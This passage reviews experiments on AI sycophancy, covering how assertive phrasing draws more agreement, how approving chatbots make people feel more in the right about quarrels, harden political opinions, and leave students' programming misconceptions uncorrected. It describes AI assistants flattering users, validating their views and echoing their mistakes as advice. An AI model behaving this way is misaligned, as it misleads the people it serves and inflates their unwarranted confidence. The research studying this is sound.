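Chandra and colleagues hold the sycophancy rate constant through a conversation. If assistants agree more with people who sound sure, a user whose confidence has grown will get more agreement, which may raise her confidence again. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how the user's phrasing changes the reply. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without a settled answer, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. One asked whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They then turned each question into ten other versions that made or denied the same claim. These were phrased as bare statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") or convictions ("I am convinced that..."), and some attributed the view to "the user" instead of "I".

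GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher on average. Among the other versions, sycophancy rose from statements (coefficient −0.14 in the statistical model) to beliefs (0.72) to convictions (0.82). First-person versions also led to more sycophancy than versions about "the user".

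Most of the rise comes from the step between a bare statement and a belief, although Dubois and colleagues attribute it to the user's certainty. On their figures, that step multiplies the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 2.4, while going from belief to conviction multiplies them by only about 1.1. In ordinary English, "I believe that early risers are healthier" sounds less certain than "early risers are healthier", so the larger step may show that models respond to a person having a view at all. Comparing belief with conviction is a cleaner test of certainty, and that effect is reliable but small.

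Both steps of the loop therefore have some support. Batista and Griffiths found that confirming examples keep people confident, and Dubois and colleagues found that models agree somewhat more with people who profess more confidence. But Dubois and colleagues used single messages written by an AI model, and neither study tracked real users through the whole loop. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes a further model, by Gallacher, in which spirals develop faster because the chatbot's sycophancy adapts to how satisfied the user is. The closest to direct evidence is *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which found that two-way influence explained the chat logs of 19 people with delusions better than influence from the user alone, although the order of messages cannot prove causation.

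If the loop operates, a user can weaken it by asking instead of asserting. Dubois and colleagues found that having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

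## Experiments on personal conflicts

Blame for a quarrel is harder to settle than a guess in the number puzzle, which was either right or wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel also usually gives only their own side. An assistant that agrees with them could make them surer that they behaved well and less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two used imagined quarrels, and the third used quarrels from the participants' own lives.

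### Imagined quarrels

In study 2a, 804 people each read one of four posts from the Reddit forum and imagined they had written it. The researchers chose posts in which the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. One was the pregnancy announcement at Christmas. In another, a woman told her sister off for asking her 16-year-old daughter to cook dinner. In the third, a 15-year-old girl told her mother at a family dinner that her aunt had really raised her. In the fourth, a wealthy parent gave a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse, and the girl's mother felt shown up.

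Each participant then read one reply, which gave a verdict on whether they were in the wrong. The sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's original responses. Cheng and colleagues created the critical replies by having GPT-4o rewrite the sycophantic ones to reach the opposite verdict, using the arguments of forum members who had blamed the poster. The critical reply to the expectant father said that he could have told his parents privately at a better time, and that such insensitivity probably helped explain why his sister-in-law might not feel close to the family.

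Participants next wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. They then rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been, from 1 to 7, and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it would not happen again. Repair intention is the average of the last three answers.

Study 2a also varied the tone of the reply. Half the participants read plain, machine-like prose, and the other half read the same content in the voice of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". In study 2b, 801 people read only the machine-like replies. The researchers told some of them that the reply came from another person and the rest that it came from an AI, although an AI had written every reply.

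### Real quarrels

For study 3 the researchers needed people who had been through a suitable quarrel. They showed volunteers four short examples:

- a partner upset about a visit to an ex's art show
- a friend angry that someone had told her crush about her feelings
- a sibling left out of a party
- a friend going through a breakup who found it hard to hear about someone else's new relationship

Of 1,713 volunteers, 881 dropped out at this stage because they had experienced nothing "very similar". After an attention check, 800 remained. The researchers chose minor quarrels in which either side might have a reasonable case, so that participants' opinions could change and the conversations would cause little distress.

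Each participant talked to GPT-4o for eight turns about a quarrel of their own. They could ask questions, argue and demand a verdict. One version of the assistant had hidden instructions to regard the user's actions as justified, and the other had hidden instructions to regard them as unjustified. Both were instructed to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest an action, such as an apology, unless the participant asked about it.

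The Decoder describes two of these conversations. In one, the sycophantic assistant approved of a participant's decision not to invite their sister and praised how they had communicated it. In the other, the critical assistant told a participant that leaving out their brother was unjustified and pressed them to consider how he saw it.

### How far the ratings moved

In all three experiments, the sycophantic group felt more in the right and was less willing to make amends than the critical group. The coefficients in the table are differences between the groups in points on the 7-point scale. The group averages are approximate, calculated from the published differences and percentages.

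| Experiment | Critical group | Sycophantic group | Coefficient (95% confidence interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived rightness** | | | | |
| 2a, imagined | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +62% |
| 2b, imagined | 3.6 | 5.1 | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +43% |
| 3, real | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | +25% |
| **Repair intention** | | | | |
| 2a, imagined | 5.2 | 3.8 | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −28% |
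| 2b, imagined | 4.9 | 3.9 | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −21% |
| 3, real | 4.7 | 4.2 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | −10% |

The 2a coefficients apply to the machine-like replies, while the averages and percentages cover both tones, which is why the two differ slightly.

The percentages are repeated most often, but they depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. If the seven answers had been numbered 0 to 6, the 62% rise would have been about 90%. Differences in scale points are easier to interpret. In the imagined quarrels, the average answer was on the "wrong" side of the scale's midpoint of 4 among participants who read a critical reply, and on the "right" side among those who read a sycophantic one. In the real quarrels, the critical group's average was close to the midpoint and the sycophantic group's was a point above it.

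Cohen's *d*, estimated roughly from the confidence intervals, is about 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 for perceived rightness in the three experiments, and about 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for repair intention. With the smallest of these effects, on repair intention in real quarrels, a randomly chosen person from the critical group would be more willing to make amends than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about 57% of the time.

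Study 2b showed new participants the machine-like replies from Study 2a, so it also serves as a replication by the same team. It found the same pattern, but the effect on perceived rightness was a quarter smaller. The size of this effect in imagined quarrels is therefore less certain than either study's interval alone suggests.

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to perceived rightness or repair intention. However, a warm tone could have changed the effect on perceived rightness by up to half a point without the experiment detecting it. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but they were swayed just as much when they thought the reply came from an AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that making assistants sound less friendly is unlikely to help, and that telling people an AI wrote the advice does not protect them.

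This also means the effect is not unique to AI. A friend who always takes a person's side would presumably do the same damage. Cheng and colleagues are concerned that chatbots approve of people's actions more often than other people do, and are available at any hour.

### Why the effect is smaller in real quarrels

The sycophantic groups rated their own rightness similarly in all three experiments, between 5.1 and 5.3. The critical groups' ratings varied more, from 3.3 in study 2a to 4.1 in study 3. The effect on perceived rightness is therefore smaller in real quarrels mainly because people whose own conduct was criticised were less willing to concede that they were wrong.

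There are several likely reasons. Someone who reads a short dilemma knows nothing else about it, so the AI's reply is a large part of their information. Someone discussing their own quarrel remembers what the other person said and did, and has probably already decided who was at fault. They can also argue back for eight turns. Their conduct may also have been easier to defend, because the researchers picked ambiguous situations for the live chats, whereas the forum had condemned the conduct in the imagined quarrels.

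The imagined quarrels may also exaggerate the effect, because participants lose nothing by admitting that an imaginary version of themselves behaved badly. The main question was how right or wrong the behaviour was. The reply had just answered almost the same question, and some participants may have repeated its answer.

The age of the conflict may also affect repair intention. Participants in study 3 recalled past conflicts, and some may have already apologised or lost touch with the other person, which would have left them little to repair whichever assistant they talked to.

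Study 3 is better evidence of what happens when people consult a chatbot about their own lives, partly because its sycophantic assistant behaved much like commercial ones.

### The messages and the transcripts

The messages participants wrote are closer to behaviour than their ratings are. In the critical group, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault. In the sycophantic group, 50% did, even though the AI had told these participants they were not at fault. But nobody was going to receive the messages, and participants were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the AI's verdict.

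In study 2a, participants wrote the message before they gave their ratings. People can become more convinced by a defence of their conduct when they write it themselves, so the exercise may have widened the gap between the groups. Most people who consult a chatbot do not have to write a justification afterwards.

Cheng and colleagues also searched the study 3 transcripts for a reason why sycophancy makes people less willing to make amends. They had GPT-4o label every reply from the two assistants, and two experts who checked a sample agreed with its labels 85% to 94% of the time. The sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the critical one did. It raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the critical assistant did so much more often. The researchers suggest that a sycophantic assistant keeps users' attention on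 themselves, which makes them less inclined to put things right.

That is plausible, but the experiment could not isolate it. An assistant can hardly tell someone that they wronged a friend without mentioning the friend, so the two assistants differed in their verdict and in their attention to the other person. A fairer test would include an assistant that supports the user and also explains how the quarrel looked to the other person.

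### Approval or criticism

These experiments are hard to interpret mainly because the comparison assistant took the opposite side, so the published difference combines the effects of approval and criticism. Every group received a verdict and gave ratings only afterwards, so we don't know what participants would have thought without one.

The published results of study 3 are consistent with different splits between the effects of approval and criticism. If people would have rated themselves 4.5 without talking to anyone, approval raised their rating by about 0.6 points and criticism lowered it by about 0.4. If they would have rated themselves 5, criticism accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two groups.

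Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval, so a neutral assistant would probably have left participants closer to the sycophantic group. If so, the effect of sycophancy compared with neutrality is smaller than the published figures.

For the imagined quarrels, the critical reply is still a useful comparison because it agreed with the forum's majority. Those experiments show how differently people judge themselves when they hear approval instead of the majority's view. In the real quarrels of Study 3, nobody knew who had been in the right, and the critical assistant was instructed to disapprove of everyone. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the sycophantic assistant was right about them. Study 3 therefore shows that an assistant's opinion sways people about their own quarrels, but it cannot show that the sycophantic assistant made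 their judgment worse.

Researchers disagree about how critical an assistant should be. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but wrote that questions of method and interpretation remain. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human standard depends on the role an AI is playing. People may treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and they expect a different amount of agreement from each, so any single standard is imperfect. Choosing a comparison assistant is difficult for the same reason, because someone who wants comfort after a quarrel needs a different reply from someone who wants a ruling on it.

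In a later preregistered experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one did not make participants blame the other person more, and it did not reduce perspective-taking (considering how things look to someone else). In a longer trial, users of a sycophantic assistant had been less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral one. The team wanted to know whether this might be because the assistant was turning people against those they had quarrelled with, and the result counts against that explanation.

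It does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions. The man who announced the pregnancy could decide that he had done nothing wrong without blaming his sister-in-law for crying. He would then score higher on perceived rightness and lower on repair intention, with no change in blame. The sycophantic reply in study 2a encouraged this view by telling him that he need not feel guilty and that it was normal for her to be upset.

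The perspective-taking result is harder to reconcile with the proposed explanation for the drop in repair intention. If sycophantic assistants lower repair intention by keeping users focused on themselves, they should also reduce perspective-taking, especially compared with a neutral assistant designed to present several points of view. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such reduction. The critical assistant may instead have made users think about the other person more than they otherwise would.

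A null result also doesn't rule out a small effect. If Ibrahim and colleagues split their participants evenly between the two assistants, each confidence interval would extend about 0.12 either side of the estimated *d*. A non-significant result could then be compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.24. Cheng and colleagues found an effect of about 0.3 on repair intention in real quarrels, even compared with a critical assistant, and Ibrahim and colleagues could have missed an effect half that size.

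There is also some evidence that approval matters when the comparison is neutral. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation, and those with the sycophantic assistant said it gave them more certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next (*d* = 0.39). However, they were rating the assistant's support, so the result does not show that they thought better of their own conduct. To separate the effects of approval and criticism, an experiment would have to measure perceived rightness and repair intention in four groups: sycophantic, neutral, critical and no conversation.

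### From intentions to amends

Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they should do, but did not follow study 3's participants to see whether they contacted the other person. People may never make an apology they agreed they should make, or may eventually make one they had said was unnecessary. At the end of the study, the researchers also rightly told participants that they had assigned the AI's stance and that it was not a real judgment. Any later behaviour would therefore reflect this correction as well as the conversation.

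The participants all lived in the United States, and Cheng and colleagues caution that the results may not hold where social norms differ. Expectations about when and to whom to apologise vary between cultures.

Published commentary has focused more on long-term effects. *Science* printed the experiments alongside *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary by the social psychologist Anat Perry. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she said that friction with other people is unpleasant but teaches us how to behave among them. In her view, people who keep receiving distorted feedback gradually become worse at dealing with others. A single conversation cannot test this claim about learning over months or years.

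Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that models tend to become more sycophantic the longer someone uses them. An eight-turn conversation may therefore understate how much approval regular users receive. But regular users also have time to talk to friends and to the person they quarrelled with, and these experiments do not show whether they would still agree with the assistant afterwards.

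## Experiments on political and policy opinions

In the quarrel experiments, everyone heard either approval or criticism, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the results. Rathje, Ye and colleagues included a group that heard neither in their experiments on political opinions, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). The three experiments involved 3,285 people and four language models. A short conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people more certain of their opinions and made those opinions slightly more extreme. A default assistant had no reliable effect on how extreme their opinions were.

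### Gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare

The first experiment was about gun control. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 1,083 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short discussion with GPT-4o, and then gave the same ratings again. There were four groups:

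- A sycophantic assistant had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view.
- A challenging assistant had instructions to question the participant's beliefs and open them to other perspectives.
- A default assistant discussed gun control without special instructions.
- In the control group, the assistant talked with participants about owning dogs and cats.

The pet chat shows how much people's ratings change just from using a chatbot and answering the same questions twice. Any further change in the other groups comes from discussing gun control or from how the assistant discussed it.

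The second experiment repeated the procedure with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. In each experiment, the researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly equal. This is useful because an assistant that nudged everyone to the left would make Democrats more extreme and Republicans less so. In a balanced sample, those changes would largely cancel out, so the assistant would not appear to make people more extreme overall.

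According to Iyer, the sycophantic assistant raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging assistant lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. He does not say which experiment these figures come from.

If the reported changes are points on a scale from 0 to 100, a supporter of gun control who started at 80 would end up at about 83 after talking to the sycophantic assistant, and an opponent who started at 20 would end up at about 17. The gap between them would grow from 60 points to 65. With the challenging assistant, it would shrink to 55.

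These changes are small. If participants' extremity was spread evenly between the midpoint and the ends of the scale, its standard deviation would be about 14 points, which would make *d* about 0.19 for the sycophantic assistant and 0.16 for the challenging one. The experiments could detect them because participants had rated their opinions beforehand, and comparing people with their own earlier answers removes most of the variation between them.

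Opinions about policy also seem to have moved less than opinions about quarrels. In the real quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, the sycophantic and critical groups differed by about 17% of the scale. Here the sycophantic and challenging groups differed by about 5%, assuming both of Iyer's figures for extremity are comparisons with the control group. Most American adults have heard arguments about gun control for years, so a chatbot has less to add. Many also start near one end of the scale, which leaves a sycophantic assistant little room to push them further.

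On the same assumption, slightly more than half of the difference comes from the sycophantic assistant and the rest from the challenging one.

Extremity is an awkward measure of persuasion for people near the middle of the scale. Someone who moves from 55 to 35 has changed sides, but her distance from the midpoint of 50 has grown from 5 points to 15. A challenging assistant that persuaded her would appear to have made her more extreme. The published fall in extremity may therefore understate how far challenging assistants changed people's minds.

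Participants who talked to a sycophantic assistant were also more inclined to think they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is surprising, because the conversations were about policy and the assistant was instructed to affirm the participant's views. Being told that your opinion is sound may feel like being told that you are clever. Published summaries of the experiments don't report the size of this effect, so it could be trivial. Individual participants who thought they were better than average were also not necessarily wrong, since many people are more intelligent than average.

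The paper was a preprint and had not yet been peer-reviewed when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026. Participants gave their final ratings straight after the conversation, so these experiments cannot show whether the changes lasted until the next day.

### The default assistant

Rathje and colleagues predicted that the default assistant would also make opinions more extreme, but it did not do so significantly compared with the pet chat. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarises the experiments as finding no effect of standard models.

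Iyer takes this to mean that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this setting. If so, it handled politics differently from quarrels, where GPT-4o sided with users even without special instructions. Developers may train their models to be more careful about abortion or gun control than about a family argument. The default assistant may also have been somewhat agreeable but given people enough information from the other side to offset this.

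With about 270 people in each group, the first experiment could have missed an effect half the size of the sycophantic assistant's. Still, people in the default group also discussed gun control, so the discussion alone probably does not explain why opinions hardened in the sycophantic group.

The default result is more relevant to most people, because they use assistants as the companies supply them. Some of them will still get something closer to the sycophantic condition. For example, a user who asks for the best arguments in favour of gun control will usually get a list of them, even if the assistant has no hidden instructions.

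### Whether challenging people moderates them

Rathje and colleagues write in their abstract that the challenging assistants decreased both the extremity and certainty of people's opinions, and Iyer's figure of 2.28 points is an explicit comparison with the control group. Some press accounts reported that these assistants made no difference to opinions compared with the control chat. That is wrong about the findings taken together, but it may be right about a particular experiment or measure, since Conlon and Schwardmann write that the specially instructed assistants only "sometimes" shifted attitudes. An effect this small could easily be statistically significant in one experiment and not in the next.

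Challenging assistants are also at a disadvantage because participants saw them as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment that led some participants to see a chatbot as politically biased, then measured how far they still agreed with a misconception after talking to it. The chatbot was less persuasive in the group that received the stronger treatment (*d* = −0.31, confidence interval −0.42 to −0.21). That group was also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20). A challenging assistant that people regarded as fair might therefore moderate opinions more than the one Rathje and colleagues used.

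### Facts and validation

In a political discussion, a sycophantic assistant usually both tells the user that their view makes sense and supplies facts that support it. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the two. Rathje and colleagues dropped the default assistant and made two versions of each remaining assistant, one that gave facts and one that gave none. They used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to check that the results did not depend on one company's model.

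If a user supports gun control, the sycophantic assistant with facts might cite figures on gun deaths and studies that favour stricter laws. The sycophantic assistant without facts might say only that her concern for safety is reasonable and that she has clearly thought about the issue. The challenging assistant with facts might cite evidence that some gun laws have had little effect, while the one without facts might ask whether she has considered why other people value owning a gun.

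When the assistants gave facts, people who had talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who had talked to the challenging one. Iyer reports that the two groups did not differ when the assistants gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drive the effect on extremity and certainty. This fits the mathematical account by Batista and Griffiths in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Validation instead made people enjoy the conversation more.

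This result implies that training an assistant to stop complimenting people would make it less enjoyable, but the assistant could still harden their opinions through the facts it chose. An assistant could also be warm towards users without making them more extreme, as long as it gave them facts from both sides.

The experiment compared sycophantic assistants with challenging ones, so it does not show how much of the gap came from facts that supported people's views and how much from facts that contradicted them. The gap was significant when the assistants gave facts and not significant when they did not, but this does not prove that its size differed between the two conditions. Validation alone could have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect, since each group had between about 240 and 300 people if the groups were of equal size.

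Validation may also matter more in other kinds of conversation. When someone asks whether they were wrong to shout at their sister, an assistant has few outside facts to select and can offer little besides its approval. The political result therefore does not show that approval was harmless in the experiments on quarrels.

Conlon and Schwardmann describe a similar result from Sun and Wang (2026), who studied attitudes towards autonomous vehicles. People trusted an AI more when it agreed with them without flattering them, but their attitudes to the vehicles were largely the same before and after the conversation. Autonomous vehicles are a much less divisive subject than abortion, so people's opinions about them should have been easier to change.

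### Chatbots that moderate opinions

Other researchers have studied chatbots mainly as a way to make political disagreement less bitter. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to one of three types of chatbot before discussing an issue online with another person. Those whose chatbot opposed their view changed their opinions more than those who talked to either of the other two types.

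Many earlier studies found that seeing opposing political opinions, especially on social media, can make people more polarized. The paper suggests that conversations work differently because people take part in them, whereas they only read posts. People also tend to feel that a chatbot judges them less than a person would, so they risk less by conceding a point. The finding is broadly consistent with the fall in extremity that Rathje and colleagues found. But the size of a change in opinion does not show whether people moved towards the middle, and participants also had a discussion with another person after the chat.

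Disagreement may entrench people with strong views rather than persuade them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots instructed to take a particular political stance and persuade them of it. Overall, the chatbots changed attitudes. The researchers read the conversations and found that people with moderate views who were open to other arguments seemed the most convinced, while some with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed.

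The evidence for entrenchment is weaker than the evidence for persuasion. It comes from an exploratory reading of what people wrote, and people may argue hard for a position without becoming surer of it. If the effect is real, extremity could have risen among the people who were most extreme to begin with, even though the average fell in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

The effect of a chatbot's agreement also depends on which party it appears to support. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants had a short conversation with a chatbot about a political issue they chose. The researchers presented the chatbot as a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other party, and separately varied whether it agreed with the participant. A Democrat who favours abortion rights would expect a fellow Democrat to agree and a Republican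 to disagree. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied such expectations, either by agreeing as a supporter of the other party or by disagreeing as a supporter of the participant's own party.

So a chatbot that agrees with its user can reduce polarization in some circumstances, but "polarization" has a different meaning here. The researchers found that people felt less hostility towards the other party (affective polarization) and thought the two sides were closer on the issues (perceived polarization). They treated the extremity of people's own positions as a separate outcome. A man could come to like Republicans more after one of them agreed with him about abortion, and still be just as certain of his opinion. Commercial assistants do not normally claim to belong to a party, so the experiment does not show what effect their agreement has.

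Most of these results are compatible if opinions depend largely on the information that an assistant supplies. Facts that support people's views make them more extreme, while opposing facts moderate many of them. A default assistant that gives some of each may leave the average opinion about where it was, or pull people back from their first inclination, as Conlon and Schwardmann found when they gave people paid decisions to make. This explanation fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues best. It is more speculative for the default assistant, because there would also be a null result if people had ignored what the assistant told them.

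Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about the wider effect on politics. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports the *Financial Times* data editor's argument that chatbots draw people towards mainstream and expert opinion, while social media draws them towards the fringes. His reason is that social media companies profit from attention and can blame their users for what appears on the site, while AI companies are responsible for their products' errors and sell to customers who want correct information, often for business decisions.

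*Designed to Agree* argues, by contrast, that chatbots can reduce polarization but that most are built to reinforce it. It cites a Collective Intelligence Project survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than traditional social platforms to make people doubt their beliefs. In the same survey, 77% wanted AI to do better at offering alternative views and corrections. The survey relied on people's own accounts and did not assign anyone to use a chatbot or a social network. The difference in doubt may therefore arise because people ask chatbots about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and encounter political arguments mostly on social media.

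The *Financial Times* argument is about which opinions people end up with, while the survey is about how often they doubt the ones they have. A chatbot could bring someone closer to expert opinion on vaccines and also make him more certain, and his certainty would then be better founded.

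## Experiments on tasks with a right answer

Extra certainty is harmful mainly when a person is mistaken, and researchers can seldom tell who is mistaken about a quarrel or immigration. They can tell when a task has a known answer, like the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Other researchers have had people with mistaken ideas work with a chatbot, then scored their work.

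### Novices repairing faulty programs

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025, revised February 2026), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, which learn from past examples to make predictions. One predicted whether a person had a high income, and the other predicted a wine's quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. One error in the income program was that its data contained ten low earners for every high earner, so the program could look accurate while missing most of the high earners.

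The students knew the basic vocabulary but had many misconceptions. For example, a student might ask how to fix underfitting (when a program is too simple to capture the pattern in its data) even though the income program had the opposite problem.

Each student repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a low-sycophancy one, both running on GPT-4.1. Before either chatbot replied, another model compared the student's question with the solutions and gave the chatbot a note on what the student seemed to have misunderstood. The sycophantic chatbot was also instructed to be sycophantic, while the other had no extra instructions and tended to correct the misunderstandings described in the note. On 80 test questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the other more accurate 68% of the time. The two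 did not differ significantly on open questions without a misconception.

The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program and rated 12 statements about it from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They then had 10 to 15 minutes to repair the program with the chatbot, and rated the statements again.

With the low-sycophancy chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing all the planted errors. With the sycophantic chatbot they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement, and their results varied so much that some students must have made the program worse.

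Students in both conditions asked a similar proportion of mistaken questions and relied on the chatbot about as often, so their own behaviour does not explain the gap. But the sycophantic chatbot gave worse advice. One student asked it a mistaken question and received irrelevant code that appeared to confirm the idea. The student, who said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," spent several turns trying to make the code run.

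Bo and colleagues classed this pattern as over-reliance. It took up about 47% of the work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the low-sycophancy one. However, they counted over-reliance only when the chatbot had confirmed the student's mistake, which the low-sycophancy chatbot did much less often, so some of this difference follows from the definition. The definition does not affect the repair scores.

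Correction by the low-sycophancy chatbot did not always work either. Another student believed the income program could not be overfitting (learning patterns in its data that do not hold elsewhere) because it used only six features. The student ignored the chatbot's correction and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

Students' ratings of the 12 statements moved towards the truth with the low-sycophancy chatbot and did not change reliably with the sycophantic one. The difference came from beliefs that were wrong at the start, as neither chatbot significantly affected correct beliefs. Students who used the sycophantic chatbot missed a correction that the other chatbot would have given them, but they did not become significantly surer of their mistakes. The data therefore support a milder claim than Bo and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy reinforces misconceptions.

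Most students did not notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic than the other. In interviews, seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy, five mentioned something else, such as formatting or tone, and twelve noticed nothing. Some blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's poor help, saying that they had asked uninformed questions. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They did sense some effects of the difference, however. They rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and thought that their program had improved more with it.

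### What 24 students can show

Every student used both chatbots, which makes the small sample more informative. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points for the difference in improvement. The sycophantic chatbot was therefore probably worse in this experiment, but its disadvantage could be anywhere from modest to very large.

The sample is too small to establish that students liked the chatbots equally. Bo and colleagues chose a sample of 24 to give themselves an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. With that sample, they would have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time.

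The estimate for the 12 statements is also fragile. On the usual reading of the statistical model, the estimated harm from sycophancy is about 22 points for students who used chatbots less and about 4 points for those who used them more. Only nine of the 24 students used chatbots less than daily, so the larger figure may be based on very few people.

The design also favoured a large difference between the chatbots, which calls for caution that a bigger sample would not remove. The low-sycophancy chatbot had an answer key, which few real assistants have, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect. They also encouraged students to state their own theories. In pilot sessions, people who asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" had received similar help from both chatbots. Dubois and colleagues likewise found that questions lead to much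 less sycophancy than assertions. A default assistant may do less damage than the sycophantic one in this experiment, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice from a default assistant moved people away from their first leanings on average.

### Mistakes that come back as advice

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, presented at AIED 2026, a conference on AI in education. Their 60 participants had an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. They worked with GPT-4o, which had no access to the right answers.

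The participants ranked items by their importance in imagined survival situations. They made a first ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. The researchers scored both rankings, and GPT-4o's advice, by how well the top six items matched an expert ranking. A perfect match scored 1, and mistakes near the top lowered the score more than mistakes further down.

On average, a participant's first ranking contained 2.2 wrong items, meaning items that the experts had not chosen. Each additional wrong item in that ranking was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's recommendations. People who started with worse rankings, and so most needed good advice, tended to get worse advice.

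Participants' final rankings also scored lower when GPT-4o repeated more of their mistakes. The difference between repeating none of them and repeating all of them was about 0.09. For instance, someone who wrongly ranked a compass among the essentials might see it in the AI's list and take this as a second opinion, when the AI had only taken it from the conversation.

But Koyuturk and colleagues did not vary how far GPT-4o copied the participants. If an item looks more useful than it is, a participant and GPT-4o could both choose it independently, and the shared mistake would look like copying. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed rankings that GPT-4o produced without seeing the participant's. They also point out that language models tend to reuse whatever is already in a conversation, so the copying may not come from a tendency to please users, although the harm to the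 participant is the same either way.

Participants did two of the four ranking tasks before a lesson on prompting and two after it. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general tips for writing clear prompts, and 32 learned tips for countering sycophancy, such as leaving out their own assumptions, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

The special lesson did not reduce the share of participants' mistakes that GPT-4o repeated, but it did make GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the participant had. Compared with the change in the other group, the odds of this fell by about three-quarters (odds ratio 0.26, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). The order in which GPT-4o placed the shared wrong items also became less like the participant's, but this similarity was higher at the start in the group given the special lesson,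 so part of the fall may have been regression to the mean.

Koyuturk and colleagues describe this as better advice, but participants' final rankings did not improve significantly. Moving a useless item from second place to fourth is a small gain, since the item should not be on the list at all. The paper appeared among the conference's late-breaking results, and Koyuturk and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

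### When confidence outruns accuracy

People's confidence matters as well as their score, because someone who gives a wrong answer but doubts it may still look it up. Their calibration, or how closely their confidence matches how often they are right, is especially important. When a well-calibrated person says she is 80% sure, she is right about 80% of the time.

Suppose such a person answers 100 questions and then shows her answers to an assistant that agrees with all of them. The agreement raises her confidence by 10 points on every answer, right or wrong.

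| | Answers | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surer answers | 50 | 40 (80%) | 80% | 90% |
| Less sure answers | 50 | 30 (60%) | 60% | 70% |
| All answers | 100 | 70 (70%) | 70% | 80% |

Her confidence matched her accuracy at first and is now 10 points higher, although she has not changed any answers. If she looks up every answer she is less than 65% sure of, she would previously have checked the 50 she was less sure of and could have caught 20 of her 30 mistakes, but now she would check none.

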